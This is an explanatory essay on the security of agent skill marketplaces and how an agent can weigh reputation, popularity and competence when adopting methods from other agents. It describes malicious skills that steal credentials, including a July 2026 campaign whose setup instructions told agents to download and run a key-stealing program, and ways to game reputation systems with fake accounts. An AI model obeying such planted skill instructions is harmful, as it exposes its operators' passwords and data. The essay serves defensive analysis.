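Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 from the directories skills.rest and skillsmp.com. After they removed duplicates, very short files, non-English skills and skills whose repositories had disappeared, 31,132 remained. A scanner that combined fixed rules with a language model checked these for 14 risky patterns and found at least one in 26.1% of them. The team called all of these patterns vulnerabilities, but the scanner could not reliably distinguish deliberate malice from careless code or from patterns that merely could enable harm. The 26.1% therefore includes skills that steal passwords as well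 as skills that don't specify which version of a package to install. The rate was 67.4% among skills for security testing, partly because such tools do suspicious-looking things for legitimate reasons.

A month later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, searched 98,380 skills from the same two directories for intentional abuse only. Pattern matching flagged 4,287. The team ran each of these several times in an isolated environment stocked with fake credentials and recorded its network traffic and file access. Two researchers examined the 762 suspicious cases by hand and confirmed 157 skills as malicious. This is a minimum, because the team did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

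In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues examined 3,984 skills for the security company Snyk in early February 2026. Their scanners found a critical problem in 534. They confirmed 76 malicious payloads by hand in a historical copy of ClawHub, but did not have time to review everything the scanners had flagged. They counted a malicious skill again each time somebody republished it under a new name or author, so the 76 include copies.

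| Skills examined | Flagged by a scanner | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 31,132 from two directories, December 2025 | 26.1% | Not tested |
| 98,380 from the same directories, January 2026 | 4.4% | 0.16% |
| 3,984, mainly from ClawHub, February 2026 | 13.4%, critical problems only | 1.9% |

Correcting for scanner errors barely changes the 26.1% figure. On 200 skills that researchers had labeled by hand, 86.7% of the scanner's flags were right, and it caught 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the true share is 0.261 × 0.867 / 0.825, or about 27%. The audits differ mainly because they measured different things. Of the 4,287 skills flagged in January, only 3.7% were malicious, so a scanner's warning justifies a closer look but is weak evidence of malicious intent.

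Snyk's results also depend on where and when it took its sample, which came from ClawHub in the week of ClawHavoc. Snyk found a critical problem of any kind in only 534 skills, which is hard to reconcile with Antiy's count of 1,184 malicious skills from the same week. The two groups may have treated versions and copies differently.

Holzbauer and colleagues studied false alarms from five scanners that had each checked the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, but all five agreed on only 33. The team suspected that many alarms arose because scanners read a skill without the rest of its project, so they sampled skills that two scanners had both rated risky and used a language model to compare each with the documentation and code around it on GitHub. Of the 2,887 flagged pairs of skill and repository, 15 (0.52% of the flagged pairs) remained suspicious.

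This is good evidence that scanners raise far too many alarms about skills that belong to ordinary software projects. Two researchers also inspected 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged them all harmless. But the comparison left out ClawHub, whose skills have no surrounding repository, so it cannot show that the alarms there were false. It also tests whether a skill fits its project, and Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could make a whole repository look harmless.

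Small differences in these rates can determine whether adoption is worthwhile. In the earlier example, a sound migration gained 1 and a leaked customer list lost 41. If every malicious skill leaked the list, the expected loss from a skill picked at random would be 0.07 at the January rate of 0.16%. At the rate Snyk confirmed on ClawHub, it would be 0.78, most of what a sound method could gain.

Malicious skills also cluster by source. Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills, and a single actor imitating well-known brands produced 54.1% of them. Similarly, one account produced over half of the skills in ClawHavoc. An adopter that can rule out a few bad publishers therefore faces a much lower risk than the market average.

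### How a method loses its origin

Hashes and signatures identify files, but an agent that has learned a method often passes it on in different words. Suppose a logistics company's agent wrote the migration procedure in twelve steps. A second agent installed it with GitHub's command, cut it to nine steps and published the result. GitHub's *gh skill publish* removes the installation details from a skill before release, including the address of the original repository. If the database agent found the nine-step version, it would think the second agent was the method's author. Comparing hashes would not correct the mistake, because the shortened file's hash is unrelated to the original's. If the second agent had explained the method in a message instead, there would be no file to compare.

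Because the address was lost, the database agent cannot find out if the first author discovers that the procedure leaves orphaned records and publishes a correction, as adopters whose files point to the author's repository can. The database agent may also credit the second agent with a design it never understood. One of the three missing steps might have been a warning that the method suits only companies that close at night.

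An agent may have a method's full address and still not find the method there. Holzbauer and colleagues followed marketplace listings to the linked repositories and found that 21,800 of the listed skills were no longer there.

Agents could trace a method back through its revisions if each agent that revised it recorded the hash of the version it received and signed its own version. SLSA's list of components could hold that hash. But this would depend on every agent reporting its source, and if one left it out, its record would look the same as a record of original work.

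### Why two copies are not two sources

An agent that has lost track of where a method came from is likely to miscount the evidence for it. Suppose the database agent starts with even odds that a method is sound. An independent source would recommend the method with probability 0.8 if it is sound and 0.2 if it is not. One recommendation multiplies the odds by 4, giving a confidence of 0.8. A second independent recommendation raises the odds to 16 to 1, a confidence of about 0.94, which is enough for the live database.

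If the second recommendation merely repeats the first, it would have appeared whether or not the method was sound. The agent's confidence should stay at 0.8, and thirty more copies should not move it. Often the agent cannot tell which case it is in. With c as the probability that both recommendations have the same root, together they multiply the odds by

(0.8c + 0.64(1 − c)) / (0.2c + 0.04(1 − c))

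To reach a confidence of 0.9, this must be at least 9, so c must be below about 0.22. Two recommendations are therefore enough only if the agent is at least about 78% sure they are independent.

An agent seldom has grounds to be sure that skills in public collections come from independent sources. Liu, Wang and colleagues gathered 54,980 scripts and removed 34,956 of them as copies of scripts in other skills. Holzbauer and colleagues downloaded skills from four sources, and about a fifth matched one they already had, since the marketplaces largely list the same GitHub repositories. Both teams compared hashes, which cannot reveal a copy that someone has reworded. Li and colleagues describe a malicious campaign in July 2026 in which the same installation instructions appeared in seven places.

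An agent that passes on another agent's method can still add evidence if it does more than repeat it. For example, an agent that ran a copied migration and inspected the records afterwards would have been less likely to recommend the migration if it were bad. Its report is therefore some evidence that the migration works, although it doesn't show that a second agent arrived at the same design independently.

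When there is no record of where a method came from, the text of two agents' versions may still show a common source. Shared mistakes are better evidence of this than shared good ideas. Two agents may each discover that dropping the indexes before copying helps, but they are unlikely to independently misspell the same table name in the same way.

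## How far can reputation and popularity be relied on?

The database agent can check a publisher's reputation, a summary of the experiences others have reported with that publisher, to find out how its earlier releases turned out. Auction sites such as eBay were the first websites to keep reputations. Researchers developed formulas for calculating reputation on these sites and on file-sharing networks. Those formulas, and the ways of cheating them, apply to agents with little change.

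### Counting good and bad outcomes

Let r be the number of a source's methods that worked and s the number that failed. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, estimate the probability that the next one will work as

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

This is equivalent to starting every source with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. A new source scores 0.5, and a source with 8 good outcomes and 2 bad ones scores 9/12, or 0.75.

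A source with 8 good outcomes and 2 bad ones scores 0.75. A source with 80 good and 20 bad scores only slightly higher, at 0.79, but that estimate is much more certain. Each score is the mean of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is, given the record. The curve is flat for a newcomer and narrows as outcomes accumulate. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) describes a trust model for software agents that measures confidence as the share of the area under this curve within a chosen distance of the estimate. For a distance of 0.1, that share is about 58% for the first source and about 99% for the second.

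The adoption threshold depends only on the estimate, so extra confidence doesn't lower it. Confidence matters because it shows whether more evidence could change the decision. Ten more successes would raise the first source's estimate from 0.75 to 0.86, but the second's only from 0.79 to 0.81.

A source with no failures reaches the database agent's threshold of 0.9 after eight successes and passes it with the ninth. If a failure would do 99 times as much harm as a success does good, the threshold would be higher, and the source would need 99 successes in a row to pass it. Even then, the score can be used to estimate p only if the new job resembles the old ones. Teacy and colleagues recommend judging a source separately for each kind of obligation, because it may handle one kind well and another badly.

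Sources also change, so Jøsang and Ismail give old outcomes less weight. Before adding each new outcome, the adopter multiplies its running totals of successes and failures by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. Suppose a source has ten successes followed by five failures. With a factor of 1, which gives old outcomes full weight, the source scores 0.65. With a factor of 0.8, it scores 0.36, which is closer to its recent results.

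But the factor discounts old successes too. With a factor of 0.8, even an endless run of successes adds up to at most 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so no source can score above 6/7, or 0.86. An adopter that needs 0.9 must use a factor above 0.875 and accept that it will be slower to notice when a source changes. This conflict arises because, as ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) point out, the beta model represents a source's behavior as a fixed probability.

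### Reports from other agents

Few adopters have dealt with the same source nine times, so most of the outcomes they count must come from others' reports. An adopter can add these reports directly to its own counts if they are honest, independent and based on the same idea of success, but often they aren't. Some reviewers lie. Forty agents that belong to one operator may send forty reports of a single migration. A reviewer whose company closes at night may sincerely praise a migration that locks every table for twenty minutes, which an adopter that runs all night might count as a failure.

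An agent using TRAVOS starts with its own experience and asks others only if its confidence is too low. It then judges each reporter by how its own dealings went after that reporter's earlier ratings. TRAVOS divides the rating scale into five equal bands, so if a reporter rates a source at 0.9, the agent finds the reporter's earlier ratings between 0.8 and 1 and counts how many of its dealings with those sources went well. If there were ten dealings and all went well, the reporter's accuracy is 0.91. If only five did, it is about 0.01. A reporter with no history gets 0.2, because one band covers a fifth of the scale.

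The adopter next discounts the report according to this accuracy, moving the reported rating toward 0.5 and widening the curve toward the flat one that represents no information. If the reporter's accuracy is near zero, the report has almost no effect, however many outcomes the reporter claims to have seen.

Teacy and colleagues tested the model in a simulated market with 101 providers and 20 reporters. When half the reporters lied as misleadingly as they could, the adopter still did better using the reports than scoring every provider at 0.5, but it did worse when all of them lied. With half the reporters lying and only ten past dealings with each reporter, an adopter that combined reports with its own experience sometimes did worse than one that used its experience alone. Twenty dealings with each reporter removed this problem, but a liar can avoid building up a history by using a new name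 for every lie.

### Forty false praises

Suppose the source of the migration file has one good outcome and four bad ones. It then creates forty accounts that each report one successful migration.

| What the adopter counts | Good | Bad | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true record | 1 | 4 | 0.29 |
| Plus 40 false reports at full weight | 41 | 4 | 0.89 |
| Plus 40 false reports at a weight of 0.05 | 3 | 4 | 0.44 |
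| Plus 800 false reports at a weight of 0.05 | 41 | 4 | 0.89 |

Discounting the reports keeps the source's score below the 0.5 a newcomer gets, but the source can offset the discount by inventing twenty times as many accounts.

Using a flat weight of 0.05 also means assuming that the adopter already has reason to distrust these reporters. Under the TRAVOS formulas, which reduce both the rating and its certainty, forty reporters with no history would raise the source's score to about 0.59, so the adopter would prefer a source that has failed four times out of five to an honest newcomer.

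People can also inflate their reputations using real accounts. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a forged painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, built by praising each other and making some honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

### Trust that spreads from a known starting point

EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed for file sharing, weights each opinion by the reputation of whoever holds it. Each peer subtracts its bad downloads from its good ones for every other peer, sets negative results to zero, and scales the rest so that they add up to 1. Call the trust that peer i places in peer j by this method c(i, j). To judge a stranger k, peer i asks the peers it knows and weights their answers by its trust in them:

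t(i, k) = sum over all j of c(i, j) × c(j, k)

A peer can ask its acquaintances whom they trust, then ask their acquaintances, and so on. After enough rounds, every peer arrives at the same set of scores. A peer's score equals the share of time a walker would spend there if it wandered the network, choosing each next peer in proportion to how much the current peer trusts it.

If a group of cheats trust only one another, this walker cannot leave the group once it enters. Even if honest peers place just 5% of their trust in the group, perhaps because it has supplied a few good files, the walker will eventually enter, and the group will end up with all the trust in the network.

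Kamvar and colleagues prevent this by choosing a few peers to trust from the start, such as the network's designers. At every step, the walker has some probability of jumping back to one of them. If that probability is 0.2 and the trusted peers are honest, the group's share g satisfies

g = 0.8 × (g + 0.05(1 − g))

which gives g = 1/6. The cheats now hold about 17% of the trust instead of all of it.

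In a simulated network where 40% of peers were malicious and vouched for one another, about 87% of downloads were fake when peers chose sources at random. With the EigenTrust reputation algorithm, about 10% were fake, much of that due to honest mistakes. But Kamvar and colleagues stress that the algorithm needs some peers that are trusted from the start, and that none of them may belong to a malicious group. An agent marketplace that adopted EigenTrust would still need another way to choose the first agents to trust.

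EigenTrust also assumes that peers who supply good files give honest opinions of other peers. Kamvar and colleagues tested malicious "spies", which supplied only genuine files and used the reputation they earned to vouch for partners that supplied fakes. To cause 5,000 fake downloads, attackers needed about 400 genuine uploads when they used spies, and more than 1,000 when each attacker mixed genuine files with fakes. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues also found that EigenTrust performs poorly against an attack by two kinds of malicious peer working together. Similarly, an agent that writes excellent migrations may still lie about the quality of its partner's migrations.

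The database agent also cannot use an EigenTrust score as p. The scores are relative, so two peers with equal scores may both be excellent or both mediocre, and a peer's own trust values do not distinguish a stranger from a peer that has served it badly. The scores can help the agent decide which source to look at first, but not whether the best source is good enough.

### Cheap names

In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as many. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows that without a central authority such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how well they coordinate. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* concludes that only trusted certification could eliminate them completely. The certifier must ensure that each participant has exactly one identity, which in practice takes manual or in-person checks,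 and must also find and revoke stolen identities.

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function resists false identities. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of who trusts whom, so that renaming the participants doesn't change the scores. An attacker can create a copy of the entire network, in which fake agents rate one another exactly as the real ones do. One fake then occupies the same position as the best-rated real agent, so a symmetric function must give both the same score.

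A function can escape this result by treating some participants differently, for example by measuring trust outward from the adopter. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which functions that follow paths or flows of trust in this way resist false identities. When trust is treated as a flow, each link can carry only a limited amount. If the database agent trusts an auditor up to 5 units, and the auditor trusts the source up to 2, at most 2 units can reach the source. Forty invented admirers add nothing unless someone the adopter already trusts, directly or indirectly, trusts them.

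Asymmetry is necessary but not sufficient to prevent manipulation. The starting peers make EigenTrust asymmetric, yet the group of cheats in the example still gained by keeping trust among its own members. If the group had passed all its trust back to honest peers, its share would have been under 4% instead of 17%. In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) compares the field to cryptography before formal proofs of security, and presents a system with a stronger, provable guarantee under very pessimistic assumptions.

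An adopter that measures trust outward from itself gives an honest newcomer with no connections a score of zero, however good its methods are. The adopter can't easily be more generous, because a cheat that has just changed its name looks like a newcomer too. In the beta system, a source with 1 good outcome and 4 bad ones can raise its score from 0.29 to 0.5 by changing its name. Something similar happened on ClawHub in February 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *341 Malicious Skills Found on ClawHub* (2026). The marketplace removed a malicious skill named "clawhub" after it had 7,743 downloads. Its publisher immediately released a variant called "clawdhub1", which gained nearly 100 installations.

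One remedy is to give every source a lower starting score. Suppose each begins with one imaginary success and four imaginary failures, which gives it 0.2. The bad source's real record now also gives it 0.2, so it gains nothing by returning under a new name. But an honest newcomer needs 36 straight successes, instead of nine, to pass 0.9.

EigenTrust gives newcomers a reputation of zero and selects a peer with no reputation 10% of the time. An attacker can flood this group with fake peers. If 990 of 1,000 unknown peers are fake, the ten honest ones together get about 0.1% of all downloads and may never get the chance to earn a reputation.

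An entry fee would make false identities more expensive, but it works only if it is more than a cheat gains from each identity and less than an honest newcomer expects to gain. Traupman notes that the cost must not discourage legitimate users. Many skills are free, so their authors may earn nothing from them, while a single stolen cloud password can be valuable. There may therefore be no fee that stops the cheats and keeps the honest authors. Kamvar and colleagues suggested requiring work instead of money, by making each new peer solve a puzzle that a computer cannot. If the newcomers are AI agents, such a puzzle would exclude the honest ones too.

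### Small favors before a large betrayal

A dishonest publisher can also build a good reputation by publishing useful skills first. Nine small, useful skills give a new publisher a score of 0.91, which is high enough for the database agent to run the publisher's tenth skill, and that skill might be a migration that copies the customer table.

Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to outcomes where more was at stake. If each small skill mattered a hundredth as much as the migration, nine successes would count as 0.09 of a success. The publisher would score 0.52 and would need more than 800 small successes to pass 0.9. This protects the adopter, but again an honest publisher of small tools faces the same requirement.

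Value weighting does not help against a source that behaves well nearly all the time. If a peer sends a virus once in every hundred requests, its beta score after a hundred requests is 0.98 if somebody noticed the virus and 0.99 if nobody did. Kamvar and colleagues describe such a peer and say that EigenTrust does not address this threat. They considered this gap tolerable because people mostly used file-sharing networks for music and video, not programs. Skill files often contain programs, and an agent may run them where they can access its operator's passwords.

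### When the agent behind the name changes

An operator can replace an agent's model, rewrite its prompt, change its tools or hand its account to someone else without changing its name. The agent's reputation is then based on outcomes that the earlier version produced. The trust model TRAVOS assumes that behavior stays constant. A forgetting factor, which gives older outcomes less weight, corrects for the change only after the new version has begun to fail.

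If the adopter knows about the change, it can discount the record at once. Suppose a peer has 18 successes and no failures, for a score of 0.95, and its operator then switches to a new model. If the adopter keeps a quarter of the old evidence, the record counts as 4.5 successes and the score falls to 0.85, below the threshold. The adopter has to judge how much to keep by how similar the peer is to what it was before the change. It might keep nearly all the evidence after a corrected typo in the prompt and none after a change of owner. It can make this judgment only if the record lists the model, prompt, tools and operator behind each outcome.

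It is a mistake to count agents as independent just because they have different names. Ten peers that run the same model with similar prompts may share the same blind spot, such as never checking for orphaned records. Their good reputations are then only partly independent evidence, and a failure by one of them is evidence against the other nine.

The registries that agents use in 2026 mostly attach records to names. A ClawHub owner account stays the same when the model behind it changes, and a listing's change log can show changes to a skill but not a change of author. Skills.sh, the marketplace that points to files on GitHub, shows how often users have installed a skill from a given repository.

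ClawHub's first system for negative feedback was also easy to manipulate. Intelligibberish reports that after researchers disclosed the ClawHavoc campaign, the marketplace began hiding any skill with more than three reports against it. If the week-old accounts that could publish there could also file reports, a rival needed only four such accounts to hide an honest skill. Weighting reports by the reporter's past accuracy would make the system harder to abuse, but warnings from new reporters would count for less.

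### What 1.7 million installations measured

Many adopters have no reputation score, so they look at download counts instead. A campaign in July 2026 shows that these counts can be a poor guide to whether a skill is trustworthy. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the campaign to a GitHub account called karli-paperclip. On July 2, the account's owner copied all the code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, including its useful skills, into a repository with a similar name.

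These skills appeared on Skills.sh on July 5 with files identical to the originals. On July 11, the attacker added malicious setup instructions to them. The skills were already eighth on the trending list that day, with about 46,600 installations across six skills. The instructions told agents to download a program from the attacker's server, run it and delete it. The program searched for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attacker.

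The skills kept trending through July. By August 2, their combined count had passed 1.7 million. The marketplace and GitHub removed them within twelve hours of Zenity's report.

The 1.7 million total counts installations, not people, and it adds together separate counts for related skills, several of which were near 300,000. If users typically installed all the related skills together, they did so perhaps 300,000 times, with some users doing it more than once. Zenity does not know how many people the attack affected.

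The files installed early on were harmless, but they had changed by July 11, so even a recommendation from a user who had carefully tested a skill on July 6 would no longer have applied. The installation count was tied to the skill's name and location, so the attacker could change the contents without resetting it. The skills also described Skills.sh, the marketplace that displayed the count, to agents as the "source of truth" for finding and updating skills.

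The same attacker published two packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Defenders looked at what the packages did and identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour, although downloads of both continued until July 26. The trending list, by contrast, counted only how many times users had installed the skills.

Popularity is evidence that a method is sound only if sound methods are more likely than unsound ones to become popular. This may hold for obvious faults, because users tend to abandon a migration that crashes. It doesn't hold for theft that doesn't disrupt the task the user sees. In August 2026, Zenity (2026) reported another malicious skill that had gone undetected for several months. It had been installed more than 250,000 times and had become one of the 150 most popular skills on a leading registry.

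Popularity can also grow without any difference in quality. In one of Kamvar and colleagues' simulations, all twenty peers were good and each download went to the most trusted peer available. In each run, a different peer became the source of nearly everything it could supply. An early lead brought more downloads, which brought more trust, and a trending list can work the same way.

A high count may even be a warning, if attackers put more effort into promotion than honest authors do. *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (Expert Insights, 2026) reports that the security company ESET analyzed roughly 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026 and judged more than 3,000 of them malicious, or about one in 300. If a malicious skill were ten times as likely as a harmless one to reach the trending list, about one trending skill in 31 would be malicious.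 If each of those leaked the customer list, for a loss of 41, the expected loss from adopting a trending skill would be about 1.3, more than the gain of 1 from a sound migration. The factor of ten is invented, but an adopter that treats popularity as reassurance assumes, usually without evidence, that the true factor is below one.

Marketplaces could make the counts more informative by resetting them to zero whenever a skill's files change. The Paperclip copies would then have lost their early lead on July 11. But honest authors would also lose their counts each time they made a correction, which might discourage them from fixing mistakes. A reset also wouldn't catch changes to a program that a skill downloads while running, as the Paperclip copies did.

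## How can an agent tell whether the source is competent?

Reputation scores and installation counts reflect other users' opinions of a source. The database agent can also judge the source directly, by checking what the source has got right, how it got its results, and whether it works on problems like the agent's own. Psychologists have studied how people make these judgments for decades, and some of the clearest evidence comes from studies of young children.

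### How young children choose whom to believe

Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, showed three- and four-year-olds films of two women naming objects. The first four objects were familiar, such as a ball or a shoe, and each woman named a fixed share of them correctly. The next four were objects the children could not name, such as a sprinkler head. For each one, the two women gave different made-up names. The experimenter had the child choose which woman to ask, and then which name was right.

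| Names the two women got right | Average share of a three-year-old's answers that matched the better woman's | Average share of a four-year-old's answers that matched the better woman's |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 75% and 25% | 51% | 62% |

The three-year-olds favored the more accurate woman only if she had made no mistakes, while the four-year-olds seemed to track how often each woman was wrong. But when one woman was right 75% of the time and the other 25%, the four-year-olds chose whom to ask no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

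The three-year-olds' rule has some justification. Suppose a competent source answers 90% of easy questions correctly and an incompetent one answers 50% correctly. Each correct answer multiplies the odds of competence by 1.8, and each wrong one divides them by 5, so one mistake nearly cancels three correct answers. If competent sources are right only 75% of the time and incompetent ones 25%, one mistake cancels only one correct answer. How much an adopter should count an error against a source depends on how often good sources make that kind of error.

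Pasquini and colleagues could not tell whether the four-year-olds counted errors or worked out proportions. The difference matters for a source with a long record. An adopter that only counts errors would trust a source with four right answers out of eight no more than one with none out of four, since each made four errors. The beta score from the reputation literature is 0.5 for the first source and 0.17 for the second.

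Children also respond to admitted ignorance. In *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005), three-year-olds preferred a speaker who knew the names of things to one who said she didn't, but did not prefer an accurate speaker to one who confidently gave wrong names. A record of accuracy can also outweigh status. Corriveau (2012) describes children who at first trusted an adult over another child, but switched when the adult proved inaccurate and the child did not. Children who had heard someone name objects correctly also trusted that person about what objects are for, which is reasonable only if the two kinds of knowledge go together.

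The children could check the women's answers because they already knew what a ball is called. The database agent can do the same by asking a peer about migrations whose results it already has. But the naming task measures only which of two sources is better. Children rarely have to choose between two informants in daily life, as Ronfard and Lane (2019) point out in *Children’s and adults’ trust in and impressions of inaccurate informants*. The database agent may have found only one migration file, and then it needs to know whether that file's author is good enough.

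### Success and prestige

Learners often lack a record of the source's right and wrong answers, so they use rougher cues. One is success, meaning how well things go for the source. Another is prestige, the attention and deference that others give the source.

*When does social learning become cultural learning?* (Heyes, 2017) describes an experiment in which four- and five-year-olds watched videos of two people doing the same thing while three bystanders looked at only one of them. The children tended to copy the choices of the person the bystanders had watched, mostly when the choice involved the same kind of activity as the video. Prestige of this sort helps if the bystanders know something the learner doesn't, but it can also rest on appearances. The paper cites a study in which American graduates in the humanities and social sciences rated research more highly when its summary included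 an irrelevant equation, while graduates in mathematics, science and engineering did not. A table of benchmark results in a skill file may similarly impress an adopting agent, especially one that cannot check the results.

Success is a more direct sign of competence, and most people look for it. Morishita, Murawski and colleagues (2025), in *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?*, had people watch two computer-generated partners play a game with three options. The options paid off 25%, 50% and 75% of the time. One partner nearly always chose the option it rated highest, while the other chose more randomly. Participants then picked one partner to watch during a new game, in which they saw the partner's winnings but not their own.

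Most of the 55 participants in the main study preferred the consistent partner, although the researchers had expected them to pick the erratic one, which would reveal more about all three options at no risk to the watcher. A further analysis that included an earlier pilot group suggested that people preferred the consistent partner mainly because it won more, and that how much information a partner revealed made no reliable difference. People who preferred the consistent partner also relied more on copying its choices.

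An agent can reasonably prefer either a more skilled or a less skilled source, depending on what it plans to do. If a database agent plans to run a peer's procedure unchanged, it should choose the peer with the best results. If it plans to design its own, it may learn more from a less skilled peer's log of eleven failed migrations, because an expert's log shows only the steps that worked.

### Why a good record can mislead

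Some sources succeed by luck. Suppose one publisher in ten has a method that works 95% of the time, and everyone else's methods work half the time. A publisher whose first five migrations all succeeded has only a 73% chance of having the 95% method.

Adopters also tend to see only the successes. If 1,000 agents try a shortcut that works 60% of the time, and only those that succeed write about it, the database agent will find 600 reports of success and none of failure. Even if every report were true and independent, the beta score would be 0.998 because it would leave out the 400 agents that failed.

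A source may have a higher success rate because its work was easier. For example, one peer might have successfully migrated 81 of 90 small databases and 3 of 10 large ones, while another successfully migrated 10 of 10 small ones and 54 of 90 large ones. The first peer's overall success rate is 84% and the second's is 64%, but the second did better on both small and large databases.

The source may also have succeeded because it had more resources. A source with five spare copies of its database can try a migration on each and keep one that works. If each attempt works half the time, at least one will work 97% of the time. An adopter with one live database and one attempt has a 50% chance of success.

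The database agent should therefore ask how many attempts a success took, who else tried the method, how hard the jobs were and what resources the peer used on them. It can't learn any of this from a skill file that reports only an eleven-minute migration.

### When everyone copies the best-looking theory

Even a complete record misleads if the test behind it is weak. Louis and Dubova (2026) studied this problem in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, using 2,301 simulations of science. Each simulation had 20 to 200 scientists exploring an artificial world with patches of regular structure amid random noise. Each scientist ran experiments and fitted a small neural network to the results as its theory. The scientists shared data, and in each round some replaced parts of their theories with parts of other scientists'. A setting called success bias determined how strongly they favored the theories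 that seemed to work best.

A theory's perceived success was how well it fit the data already collected, while its actual success was how accurately it predicted a fresh sample that the scientists never saw.

Theories looked better than they were even when nobody copied. This gap grew as the world became more complex, and success bias widened it further. The bias barely changed how good the average theory was, but it improved the worst quarter and made the best quarter worse. In the worst quarter, the median error was 114 with strong success bias and 168 without it. In the best quarter, the median error was 88 with strong success bias, even in groups that were good at recognizing sound theories, and 68 without it.

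One reason was that copying made the theories more alike, so the groups explored fewer alternatives. Another was overfitting, where a theory matches chance features of the data it was built on instead of the underlying pattern. Larger networks overfitted more. At the largest size, the most influential scientists were no better than the rest. Louis and Dubova also had an optimizer choose the settings that made theories look most successful. Compared with randomly chosen settings, its final choices ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success and the 32nd for actual success.

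Copiers did very well in the learning tournament, where an agent that performed a copied behavior found out its real payoff. The simulated scientists never found out how good a theory really was, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

The model is artificial because all the scientists in a run followed the same strategy and each could hold only one theory at a time. But its distinction between the best and the worst theories is useful. Louis and Dubova suggest that success bias suits problems where avoiding failure matters more than finding an outstanding solution. A live migration is such a problem, but the database agent should still ask how the peer's procedure did on databases the peer did not use to develop it, because a procedure tuned to one test database may pass every test there and fail on another.

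### Similar, irrelevant and opposite peers

Even a competent peer built its record on its own problems, which may differ from the agent's. Suppose the peer's method works 95% of the time on databases like its own and 40% of the time on others. To be 90% confident that the method will work, the database agent must be about 91% sure that its own database is like the peer's.

Peers can be similar to an adopter to different degrees, or even its opposite. *Trust Issues* (Lee, Chirkov and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent that searches 121 options for high rewards while watching three peers do the same. Each peer has its own set of rewards. The first peer's rewards correlate with the agent's at +0.6, so what is good for that peer is usually good for the agent. The second peer's rewards are uncorrelated with the agent's. The third's correlate at −0.6, so what is good for that peer is usually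 bad for the agent.

To see why the third peer is worth watching, measure rewards in standard deviations above or below the average, and call the correlation ρ. If a peer earns z from an option, the best straight-line prediction of the agent's own reward is

ρ × z

and the share of the variance that remains unexplained is

1 − ρ²

When a peer earns 2 from an option, the agent should expect to earn 1.2 from it if the peer is similar, 0 if the peer is irrelevant and −1.2 if the peer is opposite. The unexplained share is 64% for the similar and opposite peers and 100% for the irrelevant one. The opposite peer is therefore as informative as the similar one, provided the agent reverses the sign of the peer's earnings.

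Lee and colleagues' agent has to learn these correlations. For the options a peer has tried, it compares the rewards its own experience predicts with those the peer's results imply, and uses the comparison to adjust its estimate of ρ. The estimate starts at 0 for every peer. Over 30 choices, the estimate's average error fell from about 0.4 to about 0.2, enough for the agent to earn more than one that ignored its peers. An older model that could give a peer less weight but could not reverse its results did only about as well as learning alone, even with the most suitable weights. An agent that mixed up the similar and opposite peers did worst.

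A database agent could have something like an opposite peer. If the peer's company closes at night, the peer may rank migrations purely by speed, and the fastest may be those that lock the tables most completely. Its favorites would then be the worst choices for a company that never closes. Reversing this peer's advice is harder than in the simulation, where the agent saw the peers' poor results as well as their good ones. A peer that publishes only its favorite procedure shows the adopter what to avoid but not what to run instead. The simulated peers were also consistent. A source that is helpful on some days and harmful on others has a correlation near zero, and if it chooses those days on purpose, its motive is also in question.

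### Judgment or association?

People can also learn to choose the opposite of what a social cue favors. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, asked 285 people to choose repeatedly between two colors while seeing what others chose. The majority favored the higher-paying color in one group and the lower-paying color in the other. When everyone then faced two new colors, 92% of the first group followed the majority on their first choice, compared with 30% of the second. A similar experiment that showed other people's payoffs instead of their choices had much the same result.

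Schultner and colleagues explain this by ordinary reward learning. People give a cue more weight when following it leads to a reward and less when it doesn't, whether the cue is a color or other people's choices. In the study's last experiment, people learned less about the colors when other people's choices also predicted the reward, which suggests that a single learning process handles both kinds of cue.

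Heyes had already objected that, in much of the research on selective copying, children may copy reliable people without having any idea of reliability. In one experiment, 14-month-olds watched an adult look into a container and say "Wow". The container held a toy for some infants and was empty for others. Those who found it empty were later less likely to copy the adult when she touched a lamp with her forehead. They may have judged her unreliable, or they may just have learned that nothing interesting followed her behavior and so paid less attention to it. Japanese quail are similarly selective. They copy another bird's pecking or stepping more when that bird gets food for it.

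Heyes restricts this objection to copied actions, so it leaves open how children decide which spoken names to believe. Heyes also accepts that from about age five, children may follow explicit rules about whom to learn from, such as "doctors know about bodies", and thinks adults teach them these rules.

Association may work well for an adopter as long as the cue and competence go together. If detailed skill files have usually worked for the database agent, it may come to prefer them without assessing anyone's skill. That preference will fail once incompetent sources also write detailed files. An operator can therefore test whether an agent can judge competence by giving it a poor source that has the usual signs of a good one.

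### Copying steps that do nothing

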